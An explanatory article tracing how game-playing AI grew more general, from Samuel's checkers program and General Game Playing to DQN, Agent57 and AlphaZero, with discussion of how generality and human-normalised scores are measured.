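# How game-playing AI became more general, and what that history teaches forecasters

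## What generality means for a game-playing agent

Game-playing AI is the study of computer programs that choose moves in board games, card games and video games. Researchers have used games as a testing ground since the 1950s, largely because the rules are fixed, a program can easily play thousands of times, and the result shows how well it did. The generality of such a program is the range of different games it handles well. That range means little by itself, because people can always widen it by doing more work for each game. A claim about generality therefore needs to include what people had to redo for each game.

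For decades, people built nearly everything a program needed to play its game into it by hand. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959 while at IBM, learned by adjusting the weights in a formula for judging positions, partly by playing against a copy of itself. But Samuel had chosen what went into the formula, and the rules of checkers were part of the code. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It used custom chips to generate chess moves and an evaluation function that engineers and a grandmaster adviser had tuned largely by hand, and it could not play checkers at all.

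Google DeepMind, which built many of the later systems, now describes two quite different ambitions. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) says the laboratory's earlier work showed that AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training". It contrasts this with the newer question of whether an AI can understand and interact with any game world the way a person would.

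### Learning to play Breakout

In Breakout, a 1970s Atari game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player scores points for each broken brick and loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle. A program that plays the game is called an *agent*. At each step, it receives an *observation*, here the picture on the screen, and picks an *action*, such as moving the paddle left or right. It then gets a *reward*, a number that here equals the change in score. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most modern systems, the policy is a neural network, and its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, determine the action for each screen.

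People who sit down at Breakout already know how a ball bounces off a wall. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, ask how an agent could learn the game without that knowledge, from only the pixels, the paddle and the score. Reinforcement learning is one way: the agent tries actions, at first more or less at random, and adjusts its weights so that actions which led to reward become more likely. The hard part is delay. A shot that opens a gap at the side of the wall earns one brick now and a great many once the ball gets in behind. The agent therefore tries to maximise a sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

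r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the 2015 paper on DeepMind's Atari program DQN, sets the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a point that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

### Four things that can carry over

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts game agents by what developers can keep when they adapt an agent that plays one game well, such as Breakout, to play another, such as Pong. The table below uses the same categories.

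| Name | What carries over | What a new game still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Per-game training | The learning algorithm and its settings | A new network, with training from scratch |
| General Game Playing | A solver that accepts formal rules | A formal description of the game, or a simulator of it |
| Shared policy | The trained weights | For a game outside the training set, a separate test and often more training |
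| Test-time adaptation | The ability to learn during play | Time to explore, sometimes also demonstrations or written rules |

DQN was general in the per-game sense. Mnih and colleagues used the same algorithm, network layout and settings on 49 Atari games, but trained a separate network for each. In the nearly identical set-up of *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), training took about a week per game on a single graphics processor. The DQN team chose the settings through an informal search on five of the games, including Breakout and Pong, and then kept them fixed for the rest.

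A General Game Playing agent starts from the rules of a game. Jacques Pitrat in 1968 and Barney Pell in 1992 worked on programs for whole families of chess-like games. The field took its present form in 2005, when Stanford University's Logic Group published a Game Description Language and began an annual competition. The language can express any turn-based, finite, deterministic game in which every player sees everything. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020) explains that the language has nothing built in, so whoever describes a game must define the board and even arithmetic from scratch. According to *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019), competitors often received the rules 30 to 120 seconds before play and then had 5 to 30 seconds for each move.

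A General Game Playing program must play a game whose rules it received only minutes earlier. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) describes two that won competitions. ClunePlayer, the 2005 champion, reduced the rules to a simplified model that estimated the likely payoff, who had control and how near the game was to ending. CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007, 2008 and 2012, simulated many continuations from the current position and preferred the moves that turned out well. *Learning to Play* (2026) ranks General Game Playing as more general than AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi and Go, because people had to design AlphaZero's input and output layers by hand, while a General Game Playing program generates its own from the rules. But none of these General Game Playing programs came near AlphaZero's strength at chess.

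The General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI) brought the idea to arcade games in 2014, and Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues survey it in *General Video Game AI* (2018). A GVGAI game is a short text description of how objects behave, what happens when they collide and how the player wins or loses. Some of the games adapt old ones such as Pac-Man, and others are new. Agents compete on games they have not seen and must choose each action within 40 milliseconds (*Automatic Critical Mechanic Discovery Using Playtraces in Video Games*, 2019). In the original competition track, agents get a forward model, a simulator that shows where an action would lead, instead of the game description. *Regular Boardgames* (2017) argues that this partly contradicts the Stanford idea, since an agent can no longer reason from the rules and has to simulate. The objection seems right, and it means that "general" covered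 two different skills even within this small field. A later GVGAI track removed the simulator too and let agents improve by playing a game repeatedly.

A shared policy is one set of weights that plays many games. Gato, a 2022 DeepMind network, used the same weights for Atari games, robot control and text. A shared policy is a stronger achievement than training a separate network for each game, since one network has to hold everything it learns, but good play on the forty games a network trained on doesn't show that it can play another. Luo and colleagues treat play in a held-out game, one that the developers kept out of training, as an additional test.

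Test-time adaptation means getting better at a new game while playing it, without changing the agent's weights. The agent might keep notes, look up similar situations or write a program that predicts what each action will do. Systems vary a lot in how much outside help they need. REGENT, one of the systems in the survey by Luo and colleagues, retrieves examples from demonstrations of the new game, so somebody must already have played it. Twin works out the mechanics from its own moves. It writes its guess at the rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to search for good moves.

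Success at one of these kinds of generality is weak evidence of success at the others. DQN's results show that a recipe works on 49 games, but not whether anything learned in one game helps in the next. A Stanford-style solver can start on a new board game almost at once, yet it cannot play from a screen of pixels. An agent that picks up unfamiliar games quickly may never match a specialist that spent a week training on one of them. The resources required also differ, and include processor time, the labour of writing out rules, and large collections of recorded play. A forecast of "a general game-playing AI" that doesn't specify which kind of generality it means could be judged both true and false for the same system.

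### New levels, new modes and new games

Tests of generality also differ in what is new to the agent. A new *level* keeps the rules, controls and objective but rearranges the objects. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) explains that each GVGAI game has five levels, which share the same mechanics but differ in the number and starting positions of objects. An agent that does well on the levels it trained on but fails on new ones has probably memorised layouts. Researchers can measure this gap in performance with Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments that generate levels automatically.

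A new *mode* changes part of the same game, such as the opponents, the rewards or the way things move. Luo and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 in which Atari policies failed after fairly small changes of this kind. A new *game* can change all of these at once, along with what the controls do. For example, the joystick push that slides a paddle in Breakout steers a submarine in Seaquest. Even success at a new game is ambiguous, because the agent may have relied on navigation or object-handling skills that many games share, without working out any unfamiliar rules.

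Replaying the same level can be a very weak test of an agent. The standard Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game, and an agent can score well by repeating a memorised sequence. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) follows an earlier recommendation to add noise by making the emulator repeat the agent's previous action, instead of the new one, with probability 0.25.

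### The human-normalised score

A good Breakout score is in the hundreds and a good score in Montezuma's Revenge is in the thousands, so averaging raw points across games makes no sense. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score, which puts random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

DQN used the same algorithm and settings in Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, but its results were very different, according to the raw scores listed by van Hasselt and colleagues. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's improvement over random play was therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327% of the human's. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb, jump and fetch a key before scoring any points, random play and DQN both scored 0 and the human scored 4,366.7, so the same calculation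 gives 0%.

A professional games tester set the 100% level by practising each game for about two hours and then playing around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, with the sound off. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% of that level as broadly human-level play, and DQN passed that threshold in 29 of the 49 games. The tester's score is a reasonable benchmark, but the best human players score far higher. When Toromanoff and colleagues put human world records for 58 Atari games on the same scale, the median record was about 4,400%.

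The human reference score also varies between papers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives a human score of 6,951.6 for Ms. Pac-Man, while van Hasselt and colleagues give 15,693.4, and both credit their figure to Mnih and colleagues. DQN's 2,311 points give it a human-normalized score of 13% with the higher reference and 30% with the lower one.

### Averages, and generality apart from capability

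Averaging the normalised scores loses more information. Here are three invented agents on five games, with scores in percent.

| Agent | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| B | 460 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 180 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

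All three agents are "human-level on average", but the description fits only A. B is superb at one game and very poor at the rest, as its low median shows. C scores zero in two of the five games, which its median doesn't show but its standard deviation and individual scores do.

Real results look like this too. DQN's mean over its 49 games was 241% and its median 93.5%. On the raw scores that van Hasselt and colleagues list, three games (Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout) supply nearly half of that mean, while DQN scores under 10% in five others. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a few outliers can dominate a mean, and that zeros on nearly half the tasks don't change a median. They recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement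 Learning* (2026) still uses. It is a good way to compare two algorithms but a poor way to measure breadth, because it leaves out the bottom quarter of the scores, where the failures are. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting the share of results above each score level, which keeps the failures visible.

Even the standard deviation can mislead, since some tasks are harder than others. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. Their variances are 0.016 and 0.203, so the agent with the lower variance looks more general. But the other agent looks more general when the tasks are broken down into individual items. The low-variance agent fails every item in one of four subject areas, while the other solves the easy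 items consistently and does worse only as the items get harder.

Their remedy is to separate capability, roughly how far up the difficulty scale an agent gets, from generality, how dependably it solves everything below that point. Let ψ(h) be the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Then:

- capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh;
- spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫h·ψ(h) dh;
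- generality is 1/S.

On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, an agent that solves everything up to 5 and nothing above has a capability of 5 and a spread of 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that succeeds half the time at every difficulty also has a capability of 5, but its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. One that fails everything below 5 and solves everything above it has the same capability, but its generality is only 0.14. By this definition, a system can be general without being very capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe the large language models of 2021 in much this way, as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks.

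Under this definition, if two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. GVGAI agents do not fit this pattern, because different algorithms do best on different games.

The weak point of this measure is its difficulty scale. A maze's size and layout give some indication of how hard it is, but for 45 Atari games Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from scores, once by comparison with a human and once by ranking the players against each other. Average generality was high both times, at 0.88 and 0.83 on a version of the measure that runs from −1 to 1, and it had little to do with capability. But the calculation uses only scores, so it cannot distinguish 45 networks that each trained on one game from a single network that gets the same scores on all of them.

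## One algorithm for 57 Atari games: DQN to Agent57

Atari games became a standard test of generality because of the Arcade Learning Environment, free software released in 2012 and described in a journal article in 2013. It runs the original game code in an emulator and presents every game as a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, 18 joystick actions, and a reward equal to the change in score. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted a varied set of interesting games designed by others, so that researchers could not shape the test to suit their own methods.

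Wikipedia listed 381 Atari 2600 games in July 2012. Of these, 123 had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither adult-themed nor prototypes. Bellemare and colleagues drew 50 of the 123 at random as test games and kept five more, including Seaquest and Space Invaders, for tuning. Researchers later settled on a set of 57, and *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) traced 55 of them to this list.

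The recommended procedure was for developers to adjust their method on the five tuning games, then ideally run it on the test games once and change nothing afterwards. DISCO, a 2012 method that tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the others, which shows the risk of judging a method by the games it was tuned on. In practice, researchers kept using the same test games for years, and they knew which ones were the hardest.

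### How DQN learns a game

The learning methods of 2012 relied on features that people had designed, such as which colours appeared in which part of the screen. Most researchers avoided neural networks for this kind of learning because the estimates could diverge. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) got a neural network to work on seven games. Their program, DQN, beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three. The version that Mnih and colleagues ran on 49 games in 2015 works as follows.

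DQN shrinks each screen to an 84-by-84 greyscale image and stacks the last four, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The stack goes into a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the images and can therefore recognise a pattern wherever it appears. The network has three layers of filters, then a layer of 512 units, then one output for each action the game allows.

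Each output is a Q-value, Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. In one Pong position, where moving the paddle down meant missing the ball, the value of "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 reward for losing the point, while the value of "up" stayed high.

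Nobody gives the network the correct values, so it learns from its own later estimates. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. The target for its earlier estimate is then

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), taking the maximum over all next actions a′,

and training adjusts the weights θ to shrink the squared gap (y − Q(s, a; θ))². Say the network valued a paddle move in Breakout at 16, the ball then broke a brick for a reward of 1, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 17. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 17 = 17.83, so training nudges the 16 upwards. Over millions of such corrections, the value of a reward spreads back to the moves that led to it.

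On its own, this process is unstable. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the agent's current habits shape its data, so an agent that keeps moving left learns mostly about the left side of the screen. DQN therefore uses experience replay. It stores the last million frames and trains on random batches of 32, which mix old and new play. Raising the estimate for one situation also tends to raise it for the next, which raises the target as well. To prevent this feedback, DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network. DQN updates this copy's weights, θ⁻ in the formula, only at intervals.

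Mnih and colleagues also clipped rewards to between −1 and +1 during training. This let them use a single learning rate for games with very different scoring, but the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. It trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play.

DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis describe how it learned to tunnel behind the wall in Breakout. DQN did worst in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Gravitar.

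### Montezuma's Revenge and the problem of rare rewards

Bellemare and colleagues had already noted in 2012 that Montezuma's Revenge seemed to need high-level planning far beyond the methods they tried. A simpler and more immediate obstacle is that a player has to carry out precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards, while DQN explores only by pressing random buttons some of the time. Until it finds a first reward by chance, every r in the formula is 0 and the targets contain only the network's own estimates.

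More play hardly helped. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that DQN and three later algorithms without any special exploration method scored 2,500 points or less, even with up to 22 billion frames of play. A search program that could try out moves in the emulator scored 0. Pitfall is harder still. Its 32 rewards are scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions reduce the score, so agents learned to stand still.

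The usual remedy was a novelty bonus, an extra reward that the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty

The bonus shrinks as a situation becomes familiar, so the agent keeps seeking new situations even while its score stays at zero. By the start of 2019, the best such agents averaged about 11,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, more than double the professional tester's 4,367. None had scored above zero in Pitfall under the usual test conditions.

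Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber AI Labs, suspected two causes, which they called *detachment* and *derailment*. In detachment, an agent may explore half of one area and wander into another, having already used up the bonuses along the path back to the first. Derailment happens when the agent tries to return to a promising place, but the random actions it adds for exploration disrupt the long, exact sequence it needs to get there.

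Go-Explore, which they announced in 2018, addresses both by keeping an archive of places it has reached. It reduces each screen to an 11 by 8 grid with a few shades of grey and treats screens with the same grid as the same place. It then repeatedly picks a place from the archive, goes back there without any random actions, explores from there, and adds any new places it finds. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a second phase trains a network to imitate that route reliably when the game includes some randomness.

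Go-Explore raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge to 43,763. The average reached 666,474 when the archive also recorded the character's position, room, level and keys, and the best run passed 18 million, more than ten times the human world record. With similar information, Go-Explore averaged 59,494 in Pitfall.

How much Go-Explore shows about general agents is debatable. Its route-finding phase returned to a place by resetting the emulator to a saved state, which a human player can't do and most real tasks don't allow. Toromanoff and colleagues decided that general agents should train and test under the same conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that randomness matters in the final test, and that any available way of finding a solution beforehand is fair. That is reasonable if the aim is to solve a hard problem with a good simulator. But they had tested Go-Explore on two games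 and chosen the grid size by searching for what worked, so it was more a breakthrough in exploration than in breadth.

### Agent57

By 2019, the best agents beat the human baseline on 51 or 52 of the 57 games, but different agents failed on different games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's announcement of its next agent, names four games that had resisted the whole line of agents since DQN. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall require long exploration. Solaris and Skiing are hard because the agent must work out which early actions caused a much later reward. In Skiing, for example, missing a gate adds a five-second penalty, but the agent receives no reward until the end of the run.

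These problems call for different settings. A reward 1,000 steps away, or about a minute of play, counts for 0.00004 of its value with DQN's discount factor of 0.99 and 0.90 of its value with a factor of 0.9999. R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent, could beat the baseline in Skiing with the higher factor, but using it for every game made training very unstable. Exploration involves a similar trade-off. Never Give Up (NGU), which added novelty bonuses to R2D2, did well on the hard exploration games but did no better than random play in Surround, a fairly easy game.

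Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) solved this in *Agent57* by letting the agent choose its settings as it learns. Agent57 trains 32 policies at once, ranging from very exploratory and short-sighted to purely score-seeking and far-sighted. Each policy has its own weight β on the novelty bonus and its own discount factor γ. The bonus is larger when a screen differs more from others in the same episode, and it is multiplied by a factor of 1 to 5 depending on how unfamiliar the screen is over the whole of training.

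A controller picks one policy at the start of each training episode. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it favours policies that earned the highest game scores over the last 160 episodes, while giving some weight to ones it has rarely tried. In Skiing it soon settled on a high discount factor, and in several other games it began with exploratory policies and shifted towards score-seeking ones.

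Agent57 also uses one network to estimate game reward and another to estimate novelty. This separation let it succeed in Surround, where trapping the opponent earns a point but restarts the board, while wandering keeps producing new screens. A single network represented both goals poorly.

Badia and colleagues also tested the controller by itself, in a version of R2D2 with a family of discount factors but no novelty bonus. All percentages are human-normalised scores over the 57 games, and the last column gives each agent's fifth-percentile score.

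| Agent | Games above the human baseline | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, with Agent57's learning rule | 52 | 3,518% | 1,458% | 48% |
| The same, with the controller | 54 | 5,462% | 2,358% | 93% |
| NGU | 51 | 3,422% | 1,360% | 64% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 117% |

Agent57 was the first agent to score above the baseline in every game, but MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead, and R2D2 with the controller both had higher mean and median scores. The scores of all four agents are slightly inflated because each is the highest average the agent reached at any point in training.

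Agent57 needed up to 5 billion frames of play per game, or about 2.6 years at the console's normal speed, to pass the baseline on 51 games. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. Later work cut these amounts sharply. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in the game Alien, Agent57 averaged 3,094 points after 1 billion frames, while a newer agent, MEME, averaged 41,049 after 200 million.

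DeepMind's researchers knew from years of results which games were holding agents back, and they measured each improvement on ten especially hard games. Agent57's 57 out of 57 was therefore not the single blind test that Bellemare and colleagues had in mind. Grace considered whether the methods might suit these particular games, but thought this was unlikely to matter much because 50 of the 57 were chosen at random. She guessed that a well-funded laboratory could extend the result to all Atari 2600 games within a year. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had typically given AI an even chance of reaching that milestone by 2026. No one had tested an agent on all the games, but her argument from the random draw is a good one.

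### The dispute over the human baseline

Beating a tester who practised for two hours is a modest standard, and Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using world records instead. They set random play at 0% and the record at 100%, then rescored Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN. Its median score fell from about 200% of the tester's level to 4.2% of the record, and it beat the record in two games. With noisier controls and no access to the life counter, the median was 2.6%.

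Players set their records over several hours, while agents usually had to stop after 30 minutes. But even when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit, Rainbow's median rose only to 2.8%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that the agents that had passed the tester in all 57 games were also far from superhuman.

Badia and colleagues accept much of this. They keep the tester's score as a marker of "reasonable performance" and acknowledge that all current algorithms are far from optimal in some games. That defence is sound for a question about breadth, though it does not justify calling an agent superhuman. Earlier agents had often learned almost nothing in the games they failed, and a modest threshold is enough to detect this.

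The threshold is also much harder to pass in some games than in others. In Skiing, the tester scored −4,336.9, compared with −17,098.1 for random play and a best possible score of −3,272. The tester's score is 92% of the way from random to perfect, so an agent must play almost perfectly to pass it. In many other games, an agent can pass the threshold and still play far worse than a good human player.

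### A new network for every game

Agent57 could be trained on games that had seemed to need incompatible settings, because its controller chose settings that an engineer would otherwise have chosen. Like DQN, though, it needed a new network for each game. MIT Technology Review noted when Agent57 appeared that the program "cannot learn to play 57 games at once".

A trained network could be surprisingly narrow even within one game. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested this using the alternative modes that came with many Atari cartridges. The researchers trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then ran it without further training in modes that a person would find very similar. For comparison, they trained networks from scratch in each new mode. They also trained networks in the default mode with techniques that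 discourage memorisation, then trained them for another 50 million frames in the new mode.

| Change of mode | Trained on the default mode only | From scratch, 50 million frames | Default mode, then 50 million more frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Breakout: invisible bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders: shields move | 258.9 | 753.6 | 1,033.5 |
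| H.E.R.O.: starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 4,104.6 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The strategy "go up and avoid the cars" would work in every mode, but DQN had evidently learned something more specific. As it trained on the default mode, its performance in the modes with extra and faster traffic first improved and then got worse, a classic sign of overfitting.

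The last column suggests that the old weights did contain something reusable, though the comparison favors them because those networks trained for 100 million frames in total. A network trained for all 100 million frames on the new mode did better in H.E.R.O. (5,026.8) and very slightly better in Freeway (32.8), but worse in the other two games. Reusing weights more clearly reduces training when one default network is the starting point for many modes.

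An agent might score lower on a harder mode simply because the mode is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making games easier. For instance, they altered the emulator's memory to stop the traffic in Freeway or hold the ice blocks still in Frostbite. They then tested DQN and a range of later agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. Every agent's overall score dropped significantly.

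In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so an agent can do well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still while the ball was heading towards the agent, that shortcut stopped working. They also had 128 people each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then play an altered version, and people mostly kept up their scores. Despite the agents' failures, one called IMPALA still averaged above the human reference on the altered games. But a high score in the original game is poor evidence that an agent has learned the game as a person would understand it.

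### Learning games one after another

Researchers still use Atari for new problems. One is real-time learning in robots, for which *Physical Atari* (2026) provides a platform. Another is getting one agent to learn several tasks in sequence, as people do. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task changes the weights that the old one relied on, and the earlier skill can collapse. *ARROW* (2026) describes the difficulty as a balance between stability, which protects old skills, and plasticity, which lets the agent learn new ones quickly. Ideally, learning earlier tasks would also help the agent learn later ones faster.

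An agent can avoid forgetting entirely by storing its old parameters, as the established methods PackNet and ProgressiveNet do. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better overall results for a new method, FAME, than for either of these. But the paper's Atari tests use sequences of modes within Space Invaders and within Freeway, and changing modes is a much smaller step than changing games. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists sequential learning among the major unsolved problems of machine learning, and notes that researchers had not yet measured how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between tasks.

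## From Go to three board games: AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Agent57 learned Atari games without being given the rules. Over the same years, DeepMind worked on board games, where a program can know the rules exactly and use them to look ahead. AlphaGo, the first of these programs, played only Go and was in some ways less general than DQN, because it learned from human games and from inputs that people had designed for Go. Its successors did without most of this human help. The last of them, AlphaZero, used one algorithm to learn Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

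In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Chess programs look several moves ahead and then judge the position largely by adding up the values of the pieces. Nobody found a similar way to score positions in Go, where a stone's value depends on stones all over the board.

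From 2006 the best Go programs got around this with Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone. The method plays out many partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often. It took programs to the level of strong amateurs.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. AlphaGo's *policy network* gives every legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few. DeepMind first trained the network to predict the moves of strong amateurs in 160,000 online games. It picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other research group. A copy then improved by self-play, meaning games against earlier versions of itself. Without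 looking ahead, the improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same outcome. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each.

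During a game, AlphaGo runs thousands of simulations before each move. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is how many times the search has tried it. The total is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. AlphaGo used a value of 5 for the constant c.

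Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position and has tried three moves. The numbers here are invented.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.20 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A has the best results so far, but the next simulation tries B, because B's bonus of 5 × 0.20 × 10 / 20 = 0.50 gives it the highest total, 0.55. Say this leads to a new position that the value network scores at −0.2. AlphaGo also plays the game from there to the end with a much faster, cruder policy, and loses, which counts as −1. The average of the two values is −0.6. This lowers B's average result from 0.05 to about 0.02 and its total to 0.50, so the next simulation goes back to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

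AlphaGo judged positions using both a value network and fast playouts, and removing either one made it weaker. On the Elo scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the fast playouts, and 1,517 when the policy network chose moves with no search.

In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, though Fan Hui won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. That was 49 years after the first Go program, according to the dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

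### AlphaGo Zero: learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began with random play and trained without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that it also did without AlphaGo's fast playouts and hand-made inputs. AlphaGo's policy network had received 48 layers of information about each position, including whether a move would work in a ladder, a zigzag capture that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero received only the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it was.

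A single network now produced both the move probabilities **p** and the value v. It could teach itself because searching usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. In each position, the search produces its own probabilities **π**, according to how often it tried each move. The game then ends with a result z, which is +1 or −1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

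plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's guess towards the search's choice. If the network gives a move 10% but the search spends 60% of its visits there, training raises the 10%. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) while its opponent used 48. It learned ladders, which human beginners are taught in their first lessons, only much later in training.

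Removing human knowledge helped, but by much less than the 100–0 score suggests, because the network's design had changed too. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same games, the new one was about 1,200 Elo points stronger. Two other comparisons are fairer because both sides used the new design. In the first, a network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. In the second, the opponent was AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 and had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with Master's 4,858.

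The method was simple but expensive. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and called it the largest AI experiment up to that time.

### AlphaZero: the same algorithm for chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts about Go. A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection, so the program turned each position into eight training examples. It also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. Neither assumption holds in chess, where pawns move only forwards and draws are common. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero dropped both assumptions and used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, whereas DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search for Go.

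There were good reasons to doubt that this would work in chess. Like DQN, AlphaZero used a convolutional network, which suits Go because local patterns matter everywhere on the board. It seemed less suited to chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Programs using Monte Carlo tree search had also been much weaker at chess than those using alpha-beta search, the standard method, which assumes the best reply at every turn. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero succeeded because Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the neural network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out, while alpha-beta search can carry the worst error straight up to the final decision.

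*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported AlphaZero's final results in December 2018. AlphaZero played the champion chess program Stockfish, the champion shogi program Elmo, and, at Go, the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the input | 17 | 119 | 362 |
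| Moves the output can represent | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
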